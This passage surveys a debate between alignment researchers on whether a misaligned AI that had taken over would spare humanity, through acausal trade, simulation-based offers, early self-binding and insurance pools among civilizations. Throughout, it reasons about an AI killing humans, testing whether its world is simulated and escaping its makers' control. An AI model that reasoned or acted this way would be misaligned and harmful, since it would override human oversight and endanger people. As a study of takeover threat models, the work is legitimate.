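If sparing humans takes a trillionth of the AI's resources, a very weak motive is enough. Christiano noted that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more on protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thought it plausible that an AI would care at least slightly about the civilization that made it. He also thought that arguments from decision theory are quite strong when the AI would give up so little, and mentioned rewards from simulators and evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

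Soares replied that the post was about an AI with no interest in humans at all, and that he had not thought much about whether humanity might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo. What he had read about ECL had not convinced him. He thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of humans and dispose of the real ones.

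Yudkowsky had made no concession on this point by 2024, when he wrote MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's light. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's wealth, then about $170 billion, was $77. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but his wealth doesn't make him want one. Nor will he give $77 to everyone who asks, because he would run out of money after about two billion requests.

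Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the solar system was too big for an AI to bother with the Earth. Christiano was claiming that the AI would probably have some small motive to spare humans, so they could both be right. In the inequality, the AI needs a smaller w if sparing humans takes few resources (a low c), but someone still has to provide the reward T. If T is zero, the AI does better by killing everyone, even if it gains only a trillionth. When c is low, a small motive to kill humans is also decisive, as Christiano recognized when he said that even tiny preferences in either direction would matter more than the resources.

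Because delay accounts for a large share of what the AI would lose by sparing humans, the AI also needs less evidence to be sure enough to refuse. To withhold a star system from the humans who released it, the AI needed evidence worth 80 coin tosses. If sparing them means a month's delay, it needs only about 36. Against trading partners who offer one part in ten million, about 13 are enough, since it only needs to get w below one in 6,000.

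### What the AI could learn about its payers

The AI can use brain scans and records to investigate whether the humans who released it could tell what it would do, since this is an ordinary fact about the past. If Soares is right about present-day humans, the AI will find that they couldn't. It will then no longer have any reason to reward them that depended on its being unsure.

Updatelessness does not make this bargain work, although it might work for a bet on a coin or a digit of pi. An updateless AI can choose in advance to reward only those who could tell what it would do. Those humans would see that it was going to reward them, so they would still release it. Humans who couldn't tell would release it anyway. The AI loses nothing in either case, so this policy looks best even from its prior, unless enough other agents would punish it for cheating people who couldn't tell.

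A mature civilization elsewhere that wanted to reward the AI for sparing humans might meet the sensitivity requirement that present-day humans fail, because it could simulate an AI like this one or understand its code well enough to see what it would do. The AI can't scan the brains of such a civilization's members, so it would have to work out from general principles how well advanced civilizations predict minds like its own and what they do with the results. More thought could strengthen its reason to spare humans if it concluded that they predict such minds well and reward those that spare their makers. If it concluded instead that they can't tell what it does, or that they use all their resources locally, it would lose this reason, even if sparing humans took only a trillionth of its resources.

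## September 2024: an offer the AI must accept before it learns more

Trading partners who simulate an AI can tell what it does, which meets Soares's requirement. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* uses this to revive Nelson's 2007 scheme, with a smaller demand and a deadline. Matolcsi proposes that the AI make itself unable to harm humans before it can find out whether anyone is simulating it.

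### The terms

In the proposal, humans who have solved alignment and settled many galaxies use a small share of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations only have to fool an AI that is barely able to take over its world and has not yet built much smarter successors. If computer simulations were not convincing enough, the humans could set aside real planets under an artificial sky, let life evolve there, and watch it with tiny robots.

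When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the humans check what it does next. It should stop anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave people unharmed. It should then rewrite its own code so that it never harms humans, and let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, stepping in only to prevent them from wiping themselves out. After that it may take the rest of the universe.

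The AI has to rewrite its code before it becomes much smarter or better informed. It breaks the terms if it first builds successors that might detect the simulation, settles space on a large scale, or otherwise tries to test whether its world is real. If it keeps to the terms, the humans reveal themselves, have their own superintelligence check that the new code will hold, and give the AI ten planets in the real universe. If it breaks them, it can expect at most a server to run on.

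Matolcsi would reduce the ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI killed while taking over. He would still give the AI two planets if it left some humans alive and free permanently, or if it killed everyone but ran scans of their brains as conscious people. Soares had objected that humans could not specify what they wanted from a share of the universe. Matolcsi replies that being left alone is much easier to specify. The AI only has to predict what its simulators would reward, which resembles what it did in training.

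### Why the AI has to bind itself early

Let q be the AI's credence that it is in such a simulation. As in the first section, ten planets for one is a good trade when

10q > 1 − q

which means that q must be above 1/11. At q = 0.5, sparing humans is worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 planets.

In Nelson's example with AIXI, people survive only while the AI thinks it may be in a simulation. Matolcsi expects the AI to stop thinking so, but under his proposal, it will already have rewritten its code by the time q falls below 1/11. It will then leave humans alone even if it is certain that nobody will ever reward it.

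An AI would rather investigate whether it is in a simulation before binding itself to spare humans. If it could do so and still collect the ten planets, it would spare humans only in simulations, and the unsimulated humans would die. At q = 0.5, this would be worth 5 planets to the AI, compared with 4.5 for binding itself first. The payers therefore have to withhold the planets from any AI that investigates before binding itself, even if it has hurt no one. Investigating then earns the AI nothing in a simulation, so binding itself at once is the better choice.

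### The number of simulations

Matolcsi wants the successful humans to run so many simulations that a young AI will think it is more likely to be in one than not. Let p be the probability that humans succeed, and s the number of simulations they run if they do. If there is one unsimulated AI in each world where humans fail, then

q = ps / (ps + 1 − p)

In Matolcsi's example, humans succeed half the time and run two simulations each time, so q is two thirds. If they succeed only 1% of the time but run a thousand simulations, q is about 91%.

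A commenter called habryka thought that simulating the AI millions of times was mostly a distraction, and Greenblatt also thought the number did not matter to an AI that cares about total resources. Putting the formula for q into the condition 10q > 1 − q bears them out, since it becomes

p × 10s > 1 − p

Here 10s is the total number of planets the humans hand over. The inequality is the same as in the first section, with w = p, T = 10s and c = 1. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, should value a thousand simulations that yield ten planets each as much as one accurate prediction that yields 10,000.

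Soares had made a similar point in his first reply. If humans survive in one Everett branch in a billion and simulate the AI a trillion times there, the AI seems a thousand times more likely to be simulated than not. But those humans have only a billionth of the resources that the AIs in the other branches have, so they could not offer an AI enough to make it give up its universe. Greenblatt pointed out that Matolcsi was asking for only one planet. Soares withdrew the objection, but still held that the number of simulations made no difference.

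Matolcsi agreed that it makes no difference to an ideally rational AI of this kind. He still wanted many simulations, because the first AI to take over might not be ideally rational. If it follows causal decision theory (CDT), rewards from other branches give it no reason to spare humans, because it cannot affect those branches. But if it thinks it is probably in a simulation, it will expect sparing humans to cause the reward. Dividing ten million planets among a million simulations takes few extra resources and might persuade an AI that would ignore a trade based only on prediction.

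Matolcsi's post also includes a more ambitious deal for an AI that wants only to survive. If the AI hands its world over to a successor that shares human aims, those making the offer guarantee its survival. If it only leaves humans alone, they let it survive with a probability of 50%, and if it harms humans needlessly, with a probability of at most 25%. Greenblatt replied that anyone able to run simulations could make such an AI an offer, so humans should not expect to get most of its resources. Matolcsi accepted that the larger deal was less likely to work than he had thought. But leaving one planet alone takes so few resources that the AI could still agree to that alongside other offers.

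### Simulations run by the AI that won

Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI could run simulations too. After it has taken over and killed everyone, it could simulate young AIs in worlds where they can pursue their goals without interference. If humans would have run s simulations, and had a probability p of winning, the AI needs only about

s × p / p′

simulations to reduce its younger self's credence in being in a human-run simulation to p′. Suppose that humans win one time in a thousand and run a million simulations when they do. Each victorious AI can then bring p′ down to about 1% with 100,000 simulations. Bushnaq calls this a gross spending advantage for the AI, which wins far more often than humans do.

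These extra simulations do not by themselves make the humans' offer worse. If a young AI in one of them gets the same result whether or not it spares humans, it can ignore that possibility when it decides. The extra simulations make the AI less likely to be in a human-run simulation, where it would gain ten planets by sparing humans, and less likely to be in an unsimulated world, where it would lose one. Both probabilities fall in the same proportion, so their ratio does not change.

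To change its younger self's decision, the victorious AI would have to reward copies that kill humans. Matolcsi replied that these rewards would use most of the resources involved, and that the AI would struggle to offer more than humans. Some people would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI that values planets in proportion to their number would not. An AI that wants paperclips would also gain nothing by giving planets to its copies, because it would have turned those planets into paperclips itself.

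The objection is stronger for an AI that wants its own survival. It could conquer the universe, simulate its early life many times, and give every copy a long life. Matolcsi did not know how to reason about this strategy. He thought it might lead the AI to refuse to hand the universe over to humans, but not lead it to kill the people on Earth, since leaving them alone would take so few resources and might help the AI survive if humans were running the simulation.

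Bushnaq doubted that such an arms race would be necessary. He thought the result should depend only on each side's chance of winning and on what it could offer. If sparing humans takes c resources and humans have a probability p of winning, they must offer about c/p. He compared this to a fight over a pie that Alice would win with probability 1 − p. She might agree to leave Bob a share of about p, and Bob cannot enlarge that share by promising to simulate her. If humanity's share is enough to keep people alive for only a year, they get a year, not a billion. Greenblatt thought that a hundred-millionth of expected resources should be enough to keep them alive. On this view, a low chance of winning makes the offer less attractive, but an AI that finds it good enough still has a reason to bind itself early.

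### Guessing which AIs exist

The people running the simulations cannot observe the worlds where humans failed, so they have to guess which AIs arose there. Soares thought this would make the scheme fail. Let N be the entropy of their guesses in bits, meaning that they are as uncertain as if they were choosing among 2^N equally likely candidates. Soares argued that an AI should therefore think it about 2^N times less likely that it is simulated than that it is real. If N is 100, they would have to simulate about 10^30 AIs and give each of them ten planets to make up for that, but the reachable universe has at most 10^23 stars.

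Soares compared the payers' problem to guessing the state of a gas that started in one corner of a box and spread through it long ago. Inventing a plausible arrangement of the particles is much easier than finding one that would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Similarly, a payer could easily simulate a plausible history of Earth that never happened in any branch of appreciable measure.

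Matolcsi replied that the AI is as ignorant as the payers. It sees a planet with a certain gravity and certain people running its AI companies, but it does not know whether physics ever really produces such a world. Each new detail is equally surprising whether its world is real or simulated, so the details should not change its credence. In the example with two simulations for each success, the AI should still put q at two thirds after it learns who built it.

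He made a related reply to a commenter who thought there were too many possible AIs to compensate. Suppose there are 2^100 equally common kinds of AI, each with a different goal. Successful humans in each branch use a quantum device to choose one kind at random, and compensate only that kind. Each kind is then compensated in only one successful branch in 2^100, but it also gives up a planet in only one failed branch in 2^100, since it arises in no others. The two fractions cancel in the inequality, so the trade is as good for each kind as if there were only one.

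The commenter dxu answered that an ideal reasoner prefers simple explanations of what it observes, and that a simulation takes longer to specify because the reasoner has to describe a universe and then locate the simulation inside it. Matolcsi thought the two explanations would be about equally long, because the reasoner also has to locate an unsimulated AI on its planet. Soares replied that this would hold if the payers could run only one simulation, but that if they have 2^N to choose from, the reasoner needs another N bits to specify which one it is in.

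Neither side could convince the other, so Matolcsi proposed a $100 bet, to be decided by a panel of judges. Soares accepted, but conceded before they had finished writing the terms. Matolcsi had persuaded him that payers could avoid guessing by waiting for real civilizations in their own territory to build AIs, and then testing those AIs. Soares also accepted that AIs should take the offer even if the payers guess badly, because the AIs would end up with more resources across all worlds. This holds only if the simulations are convincing and simulated AIs do not have predictably different goals from real ones.

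Soares still thought it would be hard in practice to fool a superintelligence about whether its world was real. If he is right, payers can influence only AIs that arise near them. They would have no need to hide and could offer the AI a star in exchange for its makers, much as in the sale of brain scans Soares had described earlier. Matolcsi wanted payers to run simulations as well, to protect humans whose AI can see that no friendly aliens are within reach.

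The entropy argument therefore does not defeat the early binding. The binding would fail, however, if an AI that follows CDT already knew its world was unsimulated when it took over, because its q would be zero and it would not bind itself for any number of planets.

### Whether the winners would pay

By the time the reward is due, the humans who owe it are safe. Wei Dai commented that nothing people do today could bind them. This weakens the offer, because nobody knows whether they would choose to run the simulations. Another commenter replied that the AI would not know either, and might put the chance that they would at one half. The expected reward would then drop from ten planets to five, and q would have to be above one in six instead of one in eleven. If the chance were only one in ten, q would have to be above one half.

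Matolcsi wanted to make a promise anyway because his preferences might change. He was afraid that AI would kill everyone he loved, and was willing to gladly give up a small part of the universe to prevent that. A million years after a happy outcome, he would no longer be afraid and might think it better to fill the ten planets with happy lives. He described his promise as his present self yelling at his future self to give up the planets regardless.

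Dai asked why the future self should listen, since a child might resolve to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, and the adult would ignore it. Matolcsi thought the adult probably would comply if the child had asked for only a hundred-millionth of the money. Dai doubted that future people would feel they owed their former selves anything. He added that small fractions seem unimportant today because people benefit less and less from extra money, but that people who valued happy lives in proportion to their number would care much more about losing a hundred-millionth of their resources.

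However, not everyone has to agree. If the universe were divided equally among the 8 billion people now alive, 80 of them would own a hundred-millionth of it. Matolcsi thought somewhat more than 80 people could together fund the scheme, even if sparing humans delayed the AI by a year. Greenblatt thought an advance commitment mattered only under fairly narrow assumptions, and that telling AIs roughly how much people would give them was useful mainly because it made those people easier to predict.

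Buck Shlegeris, who works with Greenblatt at Redwood Research, advised against committing to the scheme. He thought acausal trade could be dangerous, and that people should promise only to consider the argument carefully once they have succeeded. Matolcsi accepted part of this advice. In a later comment, he promised to argue for such a scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant fraction of his resources on it, provided that no serious new objection had come up and that the scheme took only a small part of the universe.

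If an AI doubts, before it binds itself, that the winners in other worlds will give it anything in return, the offer is worth less to it and may be worth too little to accept. Once it has rewritten its code to spare humans, it will spare them even if it later learns that those winners kept everything for themselves.

### Waiting, and learning too much

Shlegeris also pointed out that the AI doesn't have to decide right away. It could leave humans alive until it was able to run powerful simulations itself, then study the proposed trade and kill them if the trade turned out not to work. Killing them then would let it use the sunlight that falls on the Earth, but it wouldn't recover what it gave up by keeping people alive during its early growth. Greenblatt thought most of the expected loss came from this early period.

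Waiting is less dangerous for humans than it sounds. By Ord's figures, an AI that has accepted a month's delay has already given up at least 20 billion times the value of the solar system. It would gain very little by killing people afterwards, so even a w of around 10^-14 could be enough to stop it. But an AI whose w had fallen to zero would still kill them.

The payers' rule against waiting works only if the AI learns too little about whether humans would have solved alignment while it prepares to bind itself. One commenter argued that even if an AI could become certain that humans would never have solved alignment, it would first need evidence, such as how intelligent they are, and that to pass the test it would have to bind itself before collecting that evidence. In reply, habryka questioned why the AI should have to act in ignorance, since the parties to an ordinary acausal trade are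 superintelligences that can take as long as they want to work things out.

They seem to have had different AIs in mind. An updateless AI that values paperclips in every branch can wait, since it would keep the bargain even after learning that its own world is unsimulated. Only an AI that would lose its reason to spare humans after learning this needs to bind itself early.

The AI also needs skill to bind itself, since it has to more or less solve alignment to make the binding last. Matolcsi would allow it as much time as it needs, but while working on the problem it is likely to learn how hard it was for humans. Suppose it concludes that they had a one-in-a-million chance of solving it. If sparing them takes only one planet, those offering the trade can still make it worthwhile by giving a little over a million planets in total. If sparing them also means a month's delay, they would have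 to give up about one part in 50,000 of everything they own, which is 200 times the one part in ten million that Matolcsi thinks people would readily offer.

Matolcsi suggested two ways to keep such a discovery from ruining the offer. The simulators could make the humans in some simulations less competent and worse coordinated than real ones. A young AI surrounded by incompetent humans might then suspect that more capable humans had built its world. The simulators could also interfere with some simulated AIs' reasoning so that they wrongly concluded that humans had almost no chance. An unsimulated AI that reached the same conclusion could not be sure it was right. This resembles Dai's reading of the bet on a digit of pi, in which the agent suspects that someone has tampered with its arithmetic. Matolcsi was not certain that tampering with a mind in this way would be ethical.

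Greenblatt raised a further problem with timing. The AI gives up the most during its takeover and just after, when it may not yet be good at predicting distant payers. If the payers know that its early conduct does not depend on what they will do, they have no reason to reward it, and the AI can work this out too. He thought a binding commitment by humanity might solve this, but Dai considered such a commitment impossible. The AI must therefore be capable enough to understand the offer and permanently rewrite its own goals, but not yet able to tell whether its world is real. If it becomes able to tell before it has finished rewriting its goals, a larger payment will not restore its reason to bind itself.

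## Late 2024: insurance agreed before knowing how hard alignment is

Matolcsi's offer works only if humans in the worlds where they succeed have enough resources to compensate AIs for sparing humans in the worlds where they fail. In the comments under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares doubted that they do. Greenblatt took him to put the chance of an AI takeover at about 85%, leaving a 15% chance that humans stay in control. Like the 20% chance discussed earlier, most of that 15% reflects uncertainty about how hard alignment is, rather than the share of Everett branches where humans stay in control. People who need rescuing from an AI are therefore probably in a world where alignment is hard and very few other versions of humanity survived to rescue them.

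By the basic inequality, if w, the weight of the payers' worlds, is 0.15, payers must offer at least 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7 planets, for each planet the AI leaves to humans. If w is 2^-75, they must offer at least 4 × 10^22 planets, about as many as there are stars within reach. Soares chose 2^-75 because it is roughly the point at which an entire universe buys a single star, not as an estimate of w. He thought the real figure could be far smaller if the survivors had to be the same people as those who died.

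### How thin the winning branches are

The share of surviving branches depends on how far back the count starts. Soares imagined people who can already hear the AI's self-replicating factories approaching. Hardly any branches that split off at that moment end well, so these people have almost no surviving versions to trade with the AI on their behalf. If the count includes every civilization that evolved anywhere, there may be many survivors, but they also have many doomed civilizations to save and less reason to care about ours.

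As a rough rule, Soares suggested counting how many quantum events with even odds would have to go well to turn a doomed population into a successful one. The number is about how many bits it would take to specify a friendly AI, given what people already know. His best guess was that saving a doomed Earth would take more than 75 such events if they started in 2024. If they started 50 years earlier, 75 would very likely be enough because they could change who was born, but the survivors would then be different people. Soares thought people cared a great deal about that difference. He had seen a friend lose a treat on the toss of a quantum coin and mourn that somebody else would get to eat it.

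Matolcsi thought that people today still had some part in their own rescue, because their decision to commit to the insurance is evidence that luckier versions of them decide the same way. Soares compared this to a child who sees a firefighter carry a woman out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child deserves almost no credit. Matolcsi replied that the comparison fits rescuers whose history split from ours long ago, but not those who are genetic copies of people now alive.

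He also thought Soares's own career was evidence against such thin branches. Quantum events influenced whether Soares was born. If all such events over 50 years could change humanity's chances by no more than 2^-75, then Soares's work could not change them by more than that either, and he would do more good by buying bednets against malaria. Greenblatt supposed that a takeover would be one in ten billion more likely if Soares had never existed. A single lucky event some 35 years ago could then have improved humanity's chances by that much. An event ten years ago that gave Soares one more healthy week of work would have improved them by about one in ten trillion. Both figures are far larger than 2^-75.

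Soares agreed that early events matter more, but pointed out that his work gets its value from the worlds where Earth is not already doomed, and that he might be in one of them. This seems to answer the objection. Matolcsi and Greenblatt show that if Soares's work is worth doing, humanity's chances can't be as low as 2^-75 on average over everything he considers possible. But humanity's chances could still be that low if alignment is hard, which is the case where humans need the help.

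The table shows how the share of surviving branches would affect a trade. The last column uses the earlier estimates of what an AI gives up by sparing humans. It assumes that the AI's trading partners in each surviving branch control as many resources as the AI does and use a millionth of them for the trade.

| Share of branches where payers survive | Planets they must offer per planet saved | The most that a millionth of their resources could pay for |
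|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5.7 | A year's delay, even with aliens expanding |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | A year's delay, if no aliens are expanding |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion | The solar system, but not a day's delay |
| 2^-75 | 4 × 10^22 | The sunlight falling on the Earth |

Greenblatt accepted that one in ten billion would be a rough basis for a trade, though that is still about 4 trillion times larger than 2^-75.

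People who are unsure which of two policies is right could, in principle, make sure that humanity survives in some branches by letting a quantum coin decide. *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* gives an example in which someone considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under one, investing in AI brings a 98% chance of catastrophe and not investing brings none. Under the other, the odds are reversed. An ordinary coin could leave humans with the wrong policy in every branch. With a quantum coin, half of the branches invest and half do not, so about half survive whichever hypothesis is true.

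The overall chance of catastrophe is 49% with either coin. But with the quantum coin, the survivors are certain to have about half of the total weight, and could save a planet in a failed branch by giving up about one of their own. The quantum coin doesn't help humans if alignment is too hard for them under both policies.

### The insurance pool

Greenblatt responded to the problem of the thin branches by bringing in other civilizations. Many of them may be in humanity's position, about to build advanced AI and unsure whether they are competent enough to control it. Suppose each reasons as it would have before learning anything about the risk. Since it does not want to die and does not know how competent it will turn out to be, it should be glad to join a pool in which the civilizations that succeed spend part of their resources on rescuing those that fail. Greenblatt first suggested at least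 a thousandth, and the discussion later turned to a millionth. The successful civilizations would give these resources to the AIs that took over, in exchange for sparing their makers. They would do this only for civilizations that would have contributed if they had succeeded.

If half of the civilizations succeed at alignment and each of them gives a millionth of its resources, each AI that took over would receive a millionth of a universe on average. Greenblatt later estimated that an AI could spare its makers and keep their environment intact with less than a billionth of its resources, so it would receive over a thousand times what it gave up. Each civilization would accept an even chance of losing a millionth of its resources, and in return its people would live in the cases where they would otherwise die.

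Soares objected that the competent civilizations can find out that they are competent by thinking a little further. He compared an incompetent civilization to a lifelong smoker who wants to form a cancer insurance pool with others when he already has a large throat tumour. The smoker could say that the others would have wanted insurance before they knew who had a tumour, but they would correctly reply that they do not smoke. They might still give him money as charity.

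Greenblatt saw this as the same difficulty as learning how the coin landed in counterfactual mugging, or looking up the 20th digit of pi. He imagined planets that each put their chance of a takeover at 50%, but could discover by thinking further that it was really 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. Judged from the 50% estimate, every planet would do better if they all made the deal before thinking further. The smoker could likewise have joined the pool at ten, before he started smoking.

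Greenblatt gave another example, in which everyone is selfish and has a one-in-ten chance of eventually owning a galaxy. At the age of ten, each person can promise a millionth of their galaxy in return for very good health insurance if they never get one. Many would accept, and the insurer would profit enormously. Real people buy life insurance early for similar reasons. Greenblatt attributed the lack of broader insurance against a low income to irrationality, legal obstacles and the tendency of people with worse prospects to be more eager to join.

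A civilization that already expects to fail can join too, but it has to promise more. With a 50% chance of success, it would have to promise one planet for each planet it wanted saved. With a 15% chance, it would have to promise 5.7, and with a 5% chance, 19.

### What it is worth to know

Soares thought none of this depended on making promises early. In Parfit's hitchhiker, he would pay the driver because, when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. He expected some civilizations to reason the same way once they were safe. They would look for points where their own history could have gone wrong, and compensate the AIs in those branches for sparing the people there. But he doubted whether they would have any reason to do the same for humanity.

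Soares thought these civilizations would have better uses for their resources. A civilization that wanted to help the dead could re-create a dead civilization without giving an AI anything. Or, if it knew of a small group of rogues at home who could have launched an AI too early, it could work out quite precisely what that AI would have wanted and make it an offer directly. Soares guessed that there were many such opportunities, and that they would use up all the resources set aside for insurance before any went to helping humans.

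Soares's other objection concerned the bet on a digit of pi. If the predictor is careless, the agent does best by calculating the digit and paying only in the imaginary case where it came out differently. A more careful predictor therefore has to check that the agent's decision does not depend on the digit, even if the agent knows it. Soares concluded that an agent should accept such terms only if they bring it more than it could gain by using the digit (the value of information). It must also make this comparison without relying on the digit.

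This is easy with a digit of pi. An agent that uses the digit can refuse to pay the $100 when the digit is even, which saves it $50 on average. An agent that ignores the digit gets $10,000 half of the time, or $5,000 on average, so it should accept, provided the predictor did not pick the digit to suit itself. A civilization's competence is different because it affects how well the civilization can think about everything, including which insurance to buy.

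Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining the pool without checking its own competence is worth 1 unit to a civilization. If it checks first, it is equally likely to find that it is competent and can make a better deal elsewhere, or that nobody will insure it. If the better deal is worth 3 units, checking first is worth 1.5 on average, so it should check before deciding. If the better deal is worth only 1.5 units, checking first is worth 0.75 on average, so it should join without checking. Soares's objection therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, which he had only guessed.

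Soares compared the pool to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print or thinks too hard about it. A competent civilization would suspect the other members of trying to cheat it, and he thought it would be partly right, because humans would be trying to get into a pool of civilizations with better odds than their own. He expected the civilizations that did join to be mostly about as doomed as ours. He conceded that this argument was not conclusive and that nobody had a full account of how to be updateless about logic.

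Greenblatt replied that the pool could work without fooling anyone, since it could consist only of civilizations that looked about as competent to Soares as humanity does. On Soares's figures, about 85% of them should fail, and it would be very surprising if more than 99.9% did. Even in the worst tenth of the cases where an AI takes over here, Greenblatt expected more than one in a thousand of the others to keep control, and he thought they would easily have the resources to rescue the rest. He put the chance of a takeover at about 35% and estimated that 30% of similar civilizations would avoid one even in the worst tenth of cases. He assumed that the successful civilizations did not have unusually little measure. He added that humans do not need to settle the details now, since only those who succeed will have to make good choices about the pool.

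### Failures that happen together

In his last reply to Greenblatt, Soares restated the argument as fairly as he could. In his version, one civilization in a thousand succeeds, and each that does spends a millionth of its resources. The AIs demand a thousand times the resources they give up by sparing their makers, to make up for distance, the resources used in arranging the trade, and competing offers. Multiplying these figures gives the share of its universe that an AI can be expected to spend on each member civilization that fails, which is about a trillionth. By the earlier estimates, that would cover a delay of about two days, but not a month.

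Soares then questioned the figure of one in a thousand. Much of the probability he gave to human extinction came from worlds where dath ilan, a fictional civilization much better organized than ours, could solve alignment but Earth could not. In those worlds, the other members of the pool would fail for the same reason. Pooling with these aliens would be little better than pooling with every branch of human history since about 12,000 years ago, and he had already said he doubted that even 1% of those branches survive.

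An average can hide this kind of correlation. Suppose there is a 15% chance that alignment is manageable and nearly every member of the pool succeeds, and an 85% chance that it is hard and only one in ten billion does. The average rate of success is about 15%, as in Greenblatt's reading of Soares. But nearly all the members who need rescuing are in the hard case, where hardly anyone survives to offer the AIs anything in return. A millionth of the survivors' resources would then be worth about 10^-16 of a universe to each AI that took over, too little to make up for even a day's delay. Greenblatt's pool needs at least some variety in how its members fail, and neither he nor Soares could show how much there is.

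Soares had two further doubts about the payments. The AI might get better offers from others who wanted something else done with the same resources. Alien members of the pool might also buy the wrong thing for humans. For example, they might have the AI give each person freedom and a budget of wishes, which many people would use in ways that killed them.

Soares questioned whether insurance would matter much compared with other ways of surviving. He thought it more likely that nearby aliens would buy scans of human brains, or that some coalition would rescue humans out of kindness, and he expected the insurance payments to be negligible by comparison. Greenblatt agreed that kindness was more likely than insurance to save humans. He still gave insurance about a 35% chance of mattering on his own view of the risk, and 20% on Soares's, assuming kindness had not already achieved most of what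 money could.

### Trading with agents who turn out not to exist

James Faville, who joined the discussion after this exchange, thought that Soares and Greenblatt had sometimes written as if present-day humans would be making the trade. Humans cannot rescue aliens or make their decisions depend on what aliens decide. A friendly AI, which humans would build if they solved alignment, could do both. This removes one of Soares's objections, because a mature AI could search for partners whose decisions depend on its own, as he expects competent civilizations to do.

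The objection about thin branches remains. If alignment was too hard for humans, their friendly AI does not exist in any branch. Faville simplified by assuming a 15% chance that the friendly AI exists in every branch descending from the present and an 85% chance that it exists in none.

Suppose the friendly AI will make six planets' worth of paperclips if it exists, and the paperclip AI will leave humans one planet if it exists. Only one of them will ever exist. Beforehand, the paperclip AI's expected gain is 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 planets and its expected loss is 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the trade is barely worth making. Afterwards, whichever AI exists gives something up and gets nothing back. If alignment was manageable, the friendly AI makes paperclips for an AI that never existed, and doing so saves nobody. If alignment was hard, the paperclip AI spares humans in exchange for paperclips that are never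 made. The bargain has the same form as the one in Dai's story about paperclips and staples.

Faville accepted that someone looking for insurance might avoid such partners. People buy insurance to be safe in the world as it turns out, and a very good offer from someone who probably does not exist adds little safety. But the buyer could first make risky trades that increase their expected resources, then use those resources to buy more reliable protection.

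An AI that simply wants more resources has no such reason to be careful. If it deals only with agents that turn out to exist, it has fewer partners to choose from and misses good offers from agents, like many humans, who care more about having enough resources than about having extra. If it also deals with agents that may not exist, it will often give things up for nothing, so its partners have to compensate it for that risk, as Omega does in counterfactual mugging. Faville expected that they very often could. On this view, the AI should weight the friendly AI's offer by the 15% chance it had of existing, and the 2^-75 figure is irrelevant.

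The friendly AI would also have to keep its side of the bargain after learning that its makers had been competent. Soares had argued that a civilization's competence is too closely tied to its own reasoning to set aside. Faville thought this was probably true of humans or aliens thinking about themselves, but he saw no reason why a mature AI's thinking should depend on how competent its makers were.

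Faville proposed a way to separate the fact the AI must set aside from everything else it knows. Whether a civilization solves alignment depends on both its physical history and logical facts about which kinds of civilization build which kinds of AI. Someone with a complete record of what people had done by 2024 still couldn't tell how things turned out without knowing how hard alignment was. The AIs could therefore take into account all the physical history up to about the present, but set aside some of the logical facts, beyond what humans now know, that determine what the history leads to. Faville thought this would be much like setting aside a digit of pi.

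This gives one possible answer to Dai's question about how much an agent should pretend not to know, though Faville did not show that an AI would choose this particular cut-off. Pretending not to know is also easier than it first seems. On Soares's reading of such bargains, an AI may use what it knows about alignment when it builds other minds, as long as its decision about humans does not depend on that knowledge. It then gives up only the resources needed to spare humans when alignment was hard, or 0.85 planets on average in the example, and gets 0.9 in return. But this still requires a definition of when a decision is independent of a logical fact, a question that Soares had set aside and Faville did not answer.

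Faville also replied to the point about competing offers. Humans would accept terms that gave an updateless AI more, as judged beforehand, than it gave up. The AI could use the gain in trades with others who also deal with agents that may not exist, so the bargain would add to its resources for other trades instead of competing for them.

He listed several reasons why an AI might still refuse:

- It might have a better opportunity that depended on when it started, or that took everything it had at the time.
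- Aliens might spend more on finding the friendly AI than the trade was worth. He did not think this plausible for an AI that came from Earth, unless each trade made later ones more expensive.
- It might strongly dislike what humans wanted it to do.
- The friendly AI might restrict how it could use its reward, which would make the reward less valuable.
- Our world might be one of uncountably many that looked equally attractive to trade with, so that hardly anyone would ever pick it.

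He was also unsure how many AIs from Earth would be updateless. He thought that even if all of them were updateless and made such trades, this might not guarantee human survival.

Faville put the chance that humanity would survive a misaligned AI "to a substantial extent" through some insurance trade at about 30%, assuming it had not already done so in some other way that took fewer resources. He also gave a 15% chance of survival through something like evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), and 10% through schemes that resemble ECL but differ from it in more important ways. He called these rough credences and said he was very uncertain about ECL. He did not say how much the three possibilities overlap, so adding the figures would not give an overall chance of survival. He did not consider it urgent for humans to work out insurance schemes, but he thought it might be urgent to understand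 more generally how agents deal with each other acausally.

Soares replied to Faville that distant partners would have trouble telling civilizations that had really died from those that merely could have existed. This led to his argument with Matolcsi about how well such partners can guess which AIs exist.

### When the AI learns that alignment was hard

Suppose an AI has taken over and, while working out how to fix its own goals, proves that humans had almost no chance of solving alignment. What it does next depends on whether it lets the proof affect how it values the bargain.

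An AI that updates on the proof will ignore anything that humanity's own friendly AI would have offered. It can still have a reason to spare humans if other civilizations succeeded where humans failed, and further study may make it more confident that they exist. This requires Greenblatt to be right that failures are not too closely correlated. If one civilization in a thousand succeeded, an offer of ten planets for one would be too low, but the pool could provide the necessary 999. The successful civilizations would also have to honor the deal after learning that they were safe, and choose humans over the other causes that Soares described. The AI doesn't have to be updateless, as long as it values paperclips in places it can't affect and follows a decision theory under which the promised reward gives it a reason to act.

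An AI that is updateless about logic could keep the bargain even if nobody anywhere had solved alignment, because it still values the bargain by its starting weights. Faville's argument requires the AI to have fixed those weights when human success still looked likely enough, which means a chance above one in eleven if the offer is ten planets for one. The AI must also work out what a friendly AI would have done in a world it now knows is impossible, and conclude that the friendly AI would have kept its side of the bargain.

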